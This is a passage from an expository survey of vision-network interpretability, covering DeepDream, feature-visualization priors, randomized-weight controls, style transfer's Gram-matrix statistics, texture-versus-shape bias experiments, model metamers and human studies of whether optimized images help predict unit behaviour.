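The training data do not fully determine what DeepDream produces. Kogan chose an earlier layer and got chalice-shaped bowls, which rarely appeared otherwise. The notebook also lets the user supply a second picture as a guide. The program then rewards activations that match the guide's, so a photograph of flowers can change the style of the result without changing the network's weights. Someone who saw only the finished picture could wrongly conclude that the network had learned mainly from flowers.

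### What DeepDream can show

Mordvintsev and colleagues say that DeepDream gives a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are. This is reasonable because, when only the choice of layer changes, early layers add strokes and simple ornaments, while later ones add eyes, animals and buildings. The pictures also show what a layer tends to amplify, and they can contain clues about the training data.

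DeepDream images cannot show what any particular unit does, because the objective combines the activations of a whole layer. A dog's face might form because some channels respond to fur and others to round, dark spots, even if no channel responds to faces. To separate the channels' effects, a researcher would have to maximize them one at a time, which is ordinary activation maximization.

The pictures are also poor evidence of what the network detected in the original photograph. *Feature Accentuation*, which uses a related method, optimized a photograph of an iguana for the classes whose scores the iguana had lowered most, including "school bus". A viewer of the result could think the network had found something like a bus in the iguana, although the original had counted strongly against that label.

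This problem affects DeepDream less in its first step, because that step gives the most weight to units that the photograph activates. Every later step starts from an altered picture. A researcher can learn what the network detected in the original by running the unaltered photograph through it once and looking at the activations.

When DeepDream turns a cloud into a bird, the bird forms because a separate program repeatedly alters the photograph. No bird forms when the network simply classifies the cloud. People often compare DeepDream's pictures to hallucinations, which wrongly suggests that the network mistakes the cloud for a bird. Antonino Greco and colleagues reported in 2021 that DeepDream videos made viewers' brain signals less regular, as psychedelic drugs do, but this is evidence about the viewers rather than the network.

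The word fits better when a network misclassifies an ordinary photograph. In one example from *Feature Accentuation*, a network labelled a barber shop as a truck. Exaggerating the features that supported this label suggested that the network had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. The researchers judged this by eye and do not report testing whether covering the curtain changed the label.

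### The same unit under different priors

If changing the prior changes a feature of the image, the trained weights alone cannot explain that feature. Images made without any prior usually look like noise to people. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives an example made for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit, an image that the network still classifies as a bell pepper.

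Fel and colleagues applied the 2017 recipe to the vision transformer FlexiViT with and without the recipe's random shifts, rotations and resizing. Removing these raised the average class score from 3.2 to 12.4 and moved the images further from photographs of their classes.

Even the way a program measures step size affects the image, as the rescaled waves of the 2017 recipe show. Other measures can make the noise worse. *Feature Visualization* reports that limiting the largest change in any single pixel gave a direction of steepest change with more fine patterns than usual.

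*Feature Accentuation* gives an example of a prior that adds a misleading pattern. Its method penalizes changes to the starting photograph, and it first measured them by the distance between pixel values. In a plain grey picture of 100 pixels, making every pixel lighter by 0.1 moves the picture a distance of √(100 × 0.1²), or 1. Making only every other row lighter by 0.1 produces stripes but moves the picture only √(50 × 0.1²), or about 0.71. The penalty is therefore smaller for faint stripes than for an even brightening, although people notice the stripes much more.

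With this penalty, faint patterns appeared all over the background. When the researchers measured departures in an early layer, which is sensitive to stripes, the changes stayed mostly on the relevant objects. Both versions used the same network, photograph and class. A viewer who saw only the first version might have wrongly concluded that the class unit responded to background texture.

Features that appear under several priors are more likely to come from the network. This evidence is limited, however, because most popular priors favour broad shapes over fine patterns. If three of them produce a smooth, rounded object, the roundness may come from their shared bias.

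### Different starting pictures

When optimization starts from noise, the particular noise usually has little effect on the final image. Erhan and colleagues found this for small images in 2009, and *Feature Accentuation* reports that conventional feature visualization mostly produces similar-looking images. What these images have in common therefore cannot come from the particular noise. But it could come from the prior or the architecture, which are the same in every run, so the similarity does not show that it comes from training.

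Starting from a photograph can have a much larger effect. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* describes how researchers changed a photograph of a school bus so that a network labelled it an ostrich, though it still looked like a school bus because the change was so slight. The optimization succeeded, but nearly everything a person could recognize in the image came from the original photograph.

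According to *Feature Accentuation*, earlier attempts to start from photographs on ordinary networks, without an image generator, tended to have one of two results. If the program kept the picture close to the original, the network's response changed but the picture did not visibly change. If the program let the picture change freely, unnatural objects spread across all of it, as in DeepDream. The paper's method produces something in between, but the researcher has to choose how much of the photograph to keep.

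How much of a starting photograph survives can depend on settings that seem minor. Step sizes that work well when starting from noise can move the image so far from the photograph in the first few steps that it never returns. Researchers tested 50 photographs on InceptionV1 and VGG11, another classifier, and found that each network had its own range of useful penalty strengths, which hardly varied between photographs. Comparing the two networks at the same strength could therefore be misleading, because it could preserve most of the photograph with one network and little of it with the other.

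The starting photograph clearly influences the result of a single DeepDream run. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, while birds and insects appeared among leaves. But if the program slightly enlarges its own output and processes it again many times, the original "becomes irrelevant", according to the notebook.

Some patterns still appear much more often than others. The notebook suggests that they have large basins of attraction, meaning that gradient ascent reaches them from many different starting pictures. So even a long run from noise doesn't give a fair sample of what the network responds to. Dogs might appear often partly because gradient ascent reaches them easily.

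### What an untrained architecture contributes

Strided layers can put grids into gradients, so an architecture can leave marks on an image even without training. For example, a filter three pixels wide, with every weight equal to 1, might move along a row two pixels at a time. Away from the ends, it covers pixels alternately once and twice, so the gradient of its summed output alternates between 1 and 2. In two dimensions, the gradient takes the values 1, 2 and 4, which form a grid even though all the weights are identical.

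The output really does rise when someone adds the grid to the picture, but the grid is poor evidence about what the network learned.

An architecture can also make pictures look natural. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, demonstrated this with an image generator that had never learned from photographs. They gave it a fixed input of random noise, z, and about two million random weights, θ. They then adjusted the weights until the generator's output, f_θ(z), matched a chosen picture, x₀:

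θ* = arg min ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖²

Given enough steps, the generator could reproduce almost anything, including pure noise. But it reproduced an ordinary photograph much faster than it did white noise or the same photograph with its pixels scrambled. Training it to copy a noisy photograph and stopping early therefore produced a cleaner photograph. On a standard set of nine pictures, this removed noise almost as well as a leading denoising method (31.0 decibels against 31.4, where higher means closer to the original).

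Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that a convolutional generator fitted to one picture learns its low frequencies (broad patterns) before its high frequencies (fine detail), so stopping early filters out the high frequencies. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) shows that the effect remains in a much simpler generator, and proves that stopping early removes noise from pictures made mostly of low frequencies. The 2017 recipe also favours low frequencies, by rescaling them. A smooth, orderly picture from either method is therefore weak evidence about the classifier.

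The untrained generator is nevertheless a useful prior for visualizing a classifier. Ulyanov and colleagues used it to reconstruct photographs from their activations in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The reconstructions were much clearer than those made with a simple penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, and at least as easy to interpret as those from a generator trained for the task. A longer version of the paper, Ulyanov (2017), reports that the method also works well for activation maximization.

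The untrained generator's main advantage here is that it has never processed a photograph of a dog or a lawn, so it has no stored dogs or lawns to add. Ulyanov and colleagues say they would not expect it to fill in a large missing part of a face correctly. If an ear appears in an image made this way for a dog unit, the generator may explain the ear's clean outline, but the ear must come from the classifier. Nobody could draw that conclusion with the trained generator that put grass under the lawn mower.

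### Replacing the classifier's weights

The opposite control keeps the method but gives the classifier random weights. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, did this for inversion, which starts from noise and adjusts the picture until the activations it produces in one layer match those of a photograph. In the 19-layer classifier VGG-19, random weights gave better reconstructions than trained ones. For one late layer, the reconstructions were better after 100 steps with random weights than after 2,000 with trained weights.

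For each layer of their main random network, they drew several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. Random weights chosen without this selection also did better than the trained ones. They concluded that these visualizations succeed mainly because of the network's structure, not its training.

That conclusion is well supported for inversion but harder to extend to activation maximization, which they did not test. An inverted picture gets its content from the activations of a target photograph. A network with random weights may mix up the photograph's details but still preserve most of them, whereas training a classifier encourages it to discard details that don't help with classification. A poor reconstruction may therefore be a result of training. Activation maximization has no target photograph, so if a random network produced a dog's ear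 from noise, the ear would have to come from the prior or from chance.

Research on saliency maps often uses a stricter version of this control. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output, and made a new map after each replacement. Maps based on the plain gradient changed, but maps from Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient backwards, stayed the same however many layers they randomized. A map that looks the same for a trained and a randomized network cannot explain what the trained one learned, so the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing this check as necessary for any explanation method.

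Nobody appears to have published this test for optimized images that start from noise. The closest is in an appendix to *Feature Accentuation*, which exaggerated a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards each of the four classes with the highest scores. With the trained network, the picture moved towards the chosen species. As more layers were randomized, it moved towards seemingly random targets, and eventually it stopped changing.

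This is some evidence that the added features depended on training. But it covers one photograph, and the researchers judged the results by eye. They also kept the penalty at the same strength throughout, and they say it came to dominate as they randomized more layers. The last pictures therefore look like a natural bird only because they are nearly the original photograph. Weakening the penalty would have shown what the random network added.

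### What would settle the question

Optimized images that start from noise would probably pass the basic randomization test, because their gradients depend directly on the weights. But passing would show little, since two runs on an unaltered network already differ pixel by pixel. Similarity scores can also fail to match what people see. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in some maps after randomizing several blocks of layers, even though one correlation measure had already fallen to about zero. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) says that, according to Yona and Greenfeld (2021), the results of such checks depend on the data, so researchers shouldn't rely on them alone.

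A more informative experiment would ask which recognizable features survive. Researchers could choose a large set of units at random and change one ingredient at a time:

- the weights: trained on the correct labels, trained on the same photographs with shuffled labels, or random
- the prior: rescaled waves, MACO's fixed magnitudes, or an untrained generator
- the start: several samples of noise and several unrelated photographs

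People who did not know how each image had been made would then record whether it contained eyes, fur, wheels and so on. If they found eyes in 80% of the images for dog units under every prior, but in only 5% when the weights were random, the eyes could be credited to training. If they still found eyes in 60% of the images from random networks, most of the eyes would come from something other than training. The shuffled labels would help to distinguish what a network learns from the labels and what it picks up just by processing the photographs.

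The experiment could show which features need trained weights and how far they depend on the other choices, but it could not give a single percentage for how much of an image comes from the weights. A recognizable pepper, for example, may need both a trained pepper unit and a prior that suppresses noise, in which case removing either would remove the whole pepper. A much smaller experiment would be enough for DeepDream's dogs. It would involve training InceptionV1 again with other classes in place of the dog breeds, then running the program on the same photograph of the sky.

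## Whether style transfer shows how a network represents style

Gatys and colleagues claimed more for style transfer than Google's engineers claimed for DeepDream. They reported as their main finding that a trained network's representations of content and style are separable, so a program can change one and keep the other. They suggested that training might produce this separation because a network that recognizes objects has to ignore changes that don't affect an object's identity, which would be easier if it represented identity and appearance separately. The 2016 version of the paper, *Image style transfer using convolutional neural networks*, also claims to offer new insights into the representations that networks learn.

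The strongest support comes from a classification experiment, although the stylized pictures are better known. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, described each ImageNet photograph by the channel correlations in the last pooling layer of the classifier VGG-19. They trained a linear classifier, which can only compute weighted sums, to name the object from this description. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 87.7% of photographs, compared with 88.6% for the full network. The kind of statistic used to represent style in style transfer therefore contains almost all the information needed to recognize objects as accurately as VGG-19 does.

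This is good evidence that the statistics matter, but it fits badly with the claim that style and content are separable. If the "style" of a photograph is enough to tell that it shows a dog, then style and content overlap a great deal.

### The algorithm

Write Fᵢₖ for the new picture's activation in channel i at position k of a layer, and Pᵢₖ for the photograph's activation there. The content loss is

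L_content = ½ Σᵢₖ (Fᵢₖ − Pᵢₖ)²

For style, the program calculates the Gram matrix of a layer. Its entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Let A be the painting's Gram matrix for the same layer, N the number of channels and M the number of positions. The layer's contribution to the style loss is

E = (1 / 4N²M²) Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)²

The style loss, L_style, is a weighted sum of E over several layers. At each step the program changes the pixels to reduce

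L = α L_content + β L_style

where α and β set the balance between the photograph and the painting. Gatys and colleagues took content from the tenth of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers, called conv4_2. They took style from five layers spread through the network, weighted equally, and set α to a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of β. When they used only the early layers for style, the program copied colours and small strokes. Adding later layers produced larger structures and smoother pictures.

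Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions, and the painting's activations are

channel 1: (1, 0, 1, 0)

channel 2: (0, 1, 1, 0)

Channel 1 has activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and channel 2 has (0, 1, 1, 0). Multiplying each channel by itself, position by position, and summing gives 2. The two channels are active together only at the third position, so their shared entry in the Gram matrix is 1. Moving the last position to the front gives (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the entries are still 2, 2 and 1. Any other reordering applied to both channels would also leave them unchanged. The style loss between the two arrangements is therefore zero, although the content loss is 3.

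A picture with activations (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) has matrix entries 2, 2 and 0. Each channel is as active as before, but the two are never active at the same place, so their shared entry is 0. That entry appears twice in the matrix, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the style loss is 2/256, or about 0.008.

### What follows from the definitions

Style transfer defines "style" as statistics that ignore position, so any network, trained or not, would give a style description that ignores layout. This part of the separation between style and content comes from the formula.

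The Gram matrix still keeps information about the contents of each patch of the image. In VGG-19's early layers, a patch is a few pixels wide. In the last pooling layer, each position receives input from a square 268 pixels wide, larger than the 224-pixel image, though pixels near the square's edge usually have little influence. One position can therefore describe most of an object, which makes the linear classifier's success less surprising. That layer's Gram matrix is also very detailed. Its 512 channels give it 131,328 distinct entries, more than five times the number of activations across the layer's 49 positions.

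Some information about position survives too. One source texture had a yellow box towards its bottom left corner, and the generated textures had a box there as well. Gatys and colleagues traced this to channels that are active only along the edges of the image, possibly because VGG-19 surrounds each layer's input with zeros.

The definitions also prevent content and style from being completely independent. VGG-19 computes conv5_1, one of the style layers, from the output of conv4_2, the content layer. A picture that matched the photograph perfectly in conv4_2 would also have the photograph's activations in conv5_1, and therefore the photograph's Gram matrix there instead of the painting's. Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that "image content and style cannot be completely disentangled" and that usually no picture satisfies both constraints. The program produces a compromise, and the user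 chooses the weights α and β by looking at the results.

VGG-19 never computes a Gram matrix. The researchers compute it from the network's activations. The linear classifier's accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but VGG-19 could be reaching its answers in some other way.

### Textures from random filters

If style transfer reveals something that a network learned, it should work much worse on an untrained network. Gatys and colleagues tested this with texture generation, which uses only the style half of the algorithm. They could not generate textures when VGG-19 had random weights, and they concluded that learned filters were crucial.

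A year later, Gatys and Bethge helped to overturn that conclusion in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2016), which used a single convolutional layer with 1,024 random filters, from 3 to 55 pixels wide. The resulting textures often rivalled those from the trained VGG-19 and were sometimes better, especially for regular patterns such as brick walls. Random filters that were all 11 pixels wide did at least as well as filters of that size fitted to natural images. The researchers suspect that the earlier attempt failed because the optimizer stopped too soon. They multiplied the loss by ten million to keep their own optimizer running.

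However, the random filters generated less varied textures from one original. The researchers also saw deeper random networks reproduce the original texture exactly. A perfect copy has zero style loss, but it is not evidence that the Gram matrix captures a texture in general. Researchers who use trained networks have to watch for copying too. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) generates textures from VGG-19's Gram matrices in 30,000 steps, a number chosen to preserve some of the original's content without making the result too similar to it.

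Kun He and colleagues also ran the full style transfer algorithm on their random networks, which had reconstructed photographs better than trained ones did. They judged the results comparable to those from a trained VGG-19, though the trained network produced slightly smoother lines and textures. They attribute the earlier failure with textures to poorly scaled weights on the layers, and their program sets these weights automatically.

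Their comparison favours the random network in two ways. They had chosen its weights by how well the network reconstructed a reference picture, and they took content from conv2_2, only the fourth convolutional layer, where a network has discarded very little of the photograph.

Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, object to the selection of weights. They used ordinary random weights, and VGG-19 still transferred style well. But they started from the photograph rather than noise, which they note can make the content loss almost unnecessary, so their result is evidence only about style.

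So training is not necessary for a convincing transfer of style. How much training helps is less clear, since most of these comparisons rely on the researchers' own judgement of a few pictures.

### Why matching statistics works

In *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) explain why the method does not depend on anything specific to a trained network. They treat the channel activations at each position in a layer as one sample. On this view, style transfer makes two sets of samples alike.

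Let f and f′ stand for positions in the new picture, and s and s′ for positions in the painting. Li and colleagues expand the squared differences between the Gram matrices and obtain

Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)² = Σ k(f, f′) + Σ k(s, s′) − 2 Σ k(f, s)

where each sum on the right covers all pairs of positions and k(u, v) = (u · v)². The function k, called a kernel, measures the similarity of two positions by multiplying their activations channel by channel, adding the products and squaring the total. The right-hand side is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two sets of samples, apart from a constant factor.

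In the small case, the similarities within the painting add up to 10. Those within the picture whose channels are never active together add up to 8, and so do those between the picture and the painting. The formula gives 8 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 2, the same total as before.

This kernel misses some differences between distributions. A channel with activations (2, 0, 0, 0) and one with (1, 1, 1, 1) both give a Gram entry of 4, so one strong response counts the same as four weak ones. Other kernels define "style" differently. The linear kernel, k(u, v) = u · v, compares only each channel's average activation, which differs between these two channels. Li and colleagues found that it produced comparable pictures, with thicker strokes in the later layers. Matching each channel's mean and standard deviation also worked.

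Several different summaries of the activations produce acceptable styles, so the correlations between channels that the original method uses are not essential. Success with the Gram matrix is therefore weak evidence that the network represents style in that form.

### Why VGG networks do it better

Trained networks differ greatly in how well they transfer style, and the better classifiers are often worse at it. ResNet-50 is more accurate than VGG-19 on ImageNet, but its stylized pictures are noisier and copy mainly colours and small-scale patterns. Wang and colleagues traced most of the difference to ResNet's residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Removing these connections from a ResNet with random weights brought its results much closer to VGG's, and adding them to a VGG-like network ruined its results.

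Their explanation is that residual connections let a large activation carry over from layer to layer and grow, so a few channels dominate the Gram matrix in the deeper layers. Suppose one entry for the painting is 100 and another is 1. An error of 10% in the large entry adds 100 to the sum of squared differences, while missing the small entry completely adds only 1. The program therefore mainly matches the few dominant patterns and reproduces the rest of the style poorly.

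Wang and colleagues' remedy keeps the network unchanged but passes its activations through the softmax function before calculating the losses. In this case, softmax evens out the activations. In an online study, people chose which of two pictures looked more like a given painting. They preferred pictures made with the smoothed version of a trained ResNet to those made with the ordinary version 83% of the time, and to those made with an ordinary trained VGG 67% of the time. With random weights, they preferred the smoothed ResNet's pictures to the ordinary VGG's 77% of the time.

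Wang and colleagues infer that the architecture matters more for style transfer than the learned weights do. Their experiments with residual connections support the claim that architecture matters. But they never asked people to compare a trained network with a random one of the same design, so they did not directly measure what the weights contribute.

The smoothing result makes it hard to interpret a bad stylization. Someone who saw only ResNet-50's ordinary pictures might conclude that the network had learned little about brushwork, even though changing the loss function would have produced much better ones. An architecture that suits style transfer also doesn't necessarily match human perception more closely in other ways. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) found, as Wang and colleagues had, that removing the residual connections from ResNets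 spread activity more evenly over the channels, but this did not bring the networks' measurements of image similarity closer to people's judgements.

### Whether classifiers rely on these statistics

A network may still rely on position-free statistics to classify photographs, even if style transfer alone can't show it. There is some reason to expect this, because InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 average each channel over all positions just before computing the class scores, and the linear kernel compares the same kind of summary.

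In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, on "texturized" photographs. They made these with the texture algorithm, which kept the Gram matrices of the originals but rearranged the parts. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the images had become hard for people to recognize.

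This experiment gives much more direct evidence than a stylized picture that the network relies on such statistics, because the researchers changed the input and recorded the network's output. However, the test favors VGG networks, because the program made the images by matching a VGG network's activations. The images may therefore preserve exactly what VGG networks respond to and lose what another network would need.

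Brendel and Bethge also built classifiers called BagNets, which score small patches of a photograph separately and average the scores, so they ignore how the patches are arranged. A BagNet using patches 33 pixels wide had the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Patches showing human fingers helped it identify a fish called a tench, because people in the training photographs tended to hold the fish up.

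BagNets do well on ImageNet without using an object's overall shape, but that doesn't establish that ordinary networks do the same. VGG-16's scores were highly correlated with the BagNet's (0.88), and distant parts of an image had largely independent effects on VGG-16's scores. In deeper, more accurate networks, distant parts interacted more.

### The cue-conflict experiment

The best-known test of this question used style transfer to give objects the wrong surface, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 of these images, covering 16 categories. They used only objects and textures that all four networks classified correctly, to ensure that the networks could recognize each on its own.

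People and networks then labelled the images. The researchers set aside every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and calculated what share of the rest matched the shape:

| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

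The style transfer algorithm uses a VGG network, which might have exaggerated VGG-16's preference for texture. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because ResNet-50, which has a very different design, scored nearly the same.

Geirhos and colleagues also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, using a faster method of style transfer. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs ranked the correct label in its top five for 92.9% of ordinary photographs but only 16.4% of repainted ones. The same architecture trained on the repainted images reached 79.0% on those and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. In the cue-conflict test, 81% of this network's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% for the network trained on ordinary photographs.

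The drop to 16.4% is a problem for the explanation of separability that Gatys and colleagues suggested, that learning to recognize objects makes a network insensitive to changes in appearance. If ResNet-50 represented an object's identity separately from its style, changing the style should have lowered its accuracy much less. Part of the drop may have occurred because the repainted images were unfamiliar, and the network was a ResNet, not the VGG-19 of the original paper. Still, the network became more tolerant of such changes only when its training images made texture useless.

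### Re-examining texture bias

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenges the cue-conflict test, partly because the "texture" in the test's images also contains colour and local shape, such as contours and parts of silhouettes. These are included because style transfer defines texture by the Gram matrix, which keeps whatever fits inside a patch. Some of the source textures consisted of whole objects repeated, such as a crowd of bottles.

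Burgert and colleagues add that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up local evidence gets more for the texture. They also suspect that participants leaned towards shape because they answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about the background. Removing the texture around the object substantially raised the measured preference for shape across 86 networks. The networks had not changed, so the score depends partly on how much of the picture the texture fills. Training on stylized images raised the score by about as much in the standard test.

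The score also hides how often a network is wrong. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual formula:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Here N_shape and N_texture are the numbers of answers that match each cue. Suppose that on 100 images, one network gives 45 shape answers and 45 texture answers, while another gives 5 of each and matches neither cue on the other 90. Both have a shape bias of 50%, although the second network can barely use either cue. The paper also shows cue-conflict images in which the supposed texture still contains visible structure from its source object.

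Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time, instead of putting different kinds in conflict, and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

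| Share of original accuracy kept | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The training data also matter, since ResNet-50 networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended much more on texture.

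The comparison between columns is uneven, though, because by the paper's measures the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 20%, although it would also have blurred the shapes. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the shuffle also creates artificial edges between the pieces.

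These results conflict with the earlier ones less than the papers' titles suggest. On a 224-pixel image, each piece of the 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. A BagNet needs only 33-pixel patches, so apart from the effect of the new edges, the shuffle should not reduce its accuracy much. The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy, which suggests that it uses structures too large to fit within one piece. The texture algorithm disrupts an image less, because it rearranges the image without cutting it along a grid and can preserve local structures larger than 37 pixels when it matches the deeper layers.

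Classifiers may well depend on statistics like those in a Gram matrix. Calling these statistics "texture" is misleading if the word suggests only fur, skin and brushwork, because they also capture much of what most people would call shape. The evidence for this dependence is strongest for VGG networks, because experiments with texturized photographs tested them directly, and weaker for recent networks with modern training.

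### Pictures with the same content for a network

The content half of style transfer assumes that two pictures with similar activations in a later layer show the same thing. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this assumption in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They adjusted noise until its activations at one stage of a network matched a photograph's, which amounts to minimizing the content loss alone. They call the result a model metamer, after the pairs of physically different colours that look identical to people.

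The researchers accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than those of two random images matched each other. In a network that processes images in one direction, activations that match at one stage also match at every later stage. People then saw each metamer briefly and assigned it to one of 16 categories.

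People easily recognized metamers from early stages. For metamers from the latest stages, their answers were close to chance in all ten standard image networks, while the networks still classified the metamers correctly. Many of these pictures looked like noise. The same pattern appeared in networks trained without labels and in networks that recognize spoken words.

Texture bias does not explain the mismatch. Training on a stylized version of ImageNet makes networks rely more on shape, but the metamers of networks trained this way were just as hard to recognize. Adversarial training made metamers considerably easier to recognize, consistent with what Engstrom and colleagues had seen in reconstructions from robust networks, but late-stage metamers were still harder to recognize than photographs. A penalty on rough images also helped, but less.

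Other networks were more likely to recognize the metamers that people found easy to recognize. Feather and colleagues infer that each network is insensitive to some differences that the task does not require it to ignore, and that these vary from network to network. If so, the "content" that a late layer preserves is partly specific to that network.

Like optimized images, metamers are very different from photographs. They show that a network responds to some strange pictures as it does to a photograph of a dog, but not that it responds the same way to photographs people can tell apart. They still undermine the idea that images with matching late activations look alike to people.

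Style transfer avoids the problem by taking content from a layer whose activations still determine most of the picture's layout. Gatys and colleagues used the tenth convolutional layer, and many later programs start from the photograph itself. The riverfront in Tübingen remains recognizable largely because the network has not yet discarded the layout at that layer. Networks with random weights preserve photographs even better, so a recognizable riverfront is weak evidence that training produced a representation of content.

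### What a convincing stylization shows

When a program turns a photograph into a plausible Van Gogh, the new picture's activations are close enough to the two targets for people to see both the scene and the painter's style. This shows that people can recognize a painter's style from local statistics, with almost no information about layout. It also shows that the network's activations contain enough information to guide the program to such a picture.

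Neither result requires the network to have learned a concept of style, and a random network can produce a similar picture. The claim that training creates separate representations of content and style needs evidence from the network's behaviour, and most of the available evidence is against it. VGG-19's style statistics contain information about which object a photograph shows, and an ordinary ResNet-50 usually fails to recognize an object when the image's style changes.

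Style transfer has been more useful for making test images than as an explanation of networks in itself. For example, a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin provides evidence about ResNet-50 only when someone tests the network on it. ResNet-50 labels the picture an Indian elephant.

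## Whether people can predict a unit's behaviour from the images

Experiments can measure how often people correctly predict the behaviour of real units, which the theorems about strongest-activating images do not determine. If an image explains a unit, people who have seen it should predict the unit's response to new inputs better than people who have not. The study of MACO's images tested this only for class units. Units inside a network are a fairer test because they have no labels that would make the answer easy to guess.

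Researchers in Tübingen ran the main experiments on such units. Two of them, Robert Geirhos and Roland Zimmermann, later worked on the theorems.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested channels from many layers of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They optimized images with the 2017 recipe and compared them with dataset examples, which are real photographs that strongly activate the channel. They had intended the photographs only as a simple baseline.

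In the standard trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The references were either all optimized images or all photographs. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range of activation, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. After answering, the participant learned which photograph was correct. Random guessing would score about 50%.

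| Participants | References shown | Optimized images | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (10 people) | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second group (23 people) | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second group (23 people) | One strong | 65% | 73% |

The optimized images helped, since people in the first group scored close to chance when they saw no references. Dataset examples helped more. When people answered correctly, they were also more confident with dataset examples and about 3.7 seconds faster.

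These percentages look higher than they are because guessing alone gives 50%. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest. Then

score = k + (1 − k)/2

A score of 82% corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of trials, and 92% corresponds to 84%. With a single reference, the scores correspond to knowing the answer in 30% of trials for an optimized image and 46% for a photograph.

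How much better photographs did than optimized images is uncertain, because the score for optimized images differed by ten points between the two groups, even though both saw the same kinds of reference. It is more certain that photographs did better, because they did so in every arrangement of references that the researchers tried and in most layers.

The experiment also tested whether published optimized images look informative only because researchers hand-pick the units. People did slightly better on channels chosen for their clear images than on random ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People with experience of neural networks did no better than lay people. Some participants found the optimized images intuitive, while others found them exhausting. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

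One objection is that the test favours photographs, because the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. They add that advocates of optimized images consider it an advantage that these images don't have to look like photographs, because this is supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to.

That is a good reply to the question of which images help people predict responses to photographs, but it is less convincing as evidence that people have understood the unit. If a unit responds to feathers, its dataset examples will mostly show birds, so a participant can pick the new photograph of a bird without knowing whether the feathers, the beak or the branch matters. An optimized image showing only feathers would be more precise but might be harder to match to a whole bird.

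### Covering part of a photograph

If optimized images separate what causes a unit's activation from what only accompanies it, they should help most when people judge which part of a photograph affects the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

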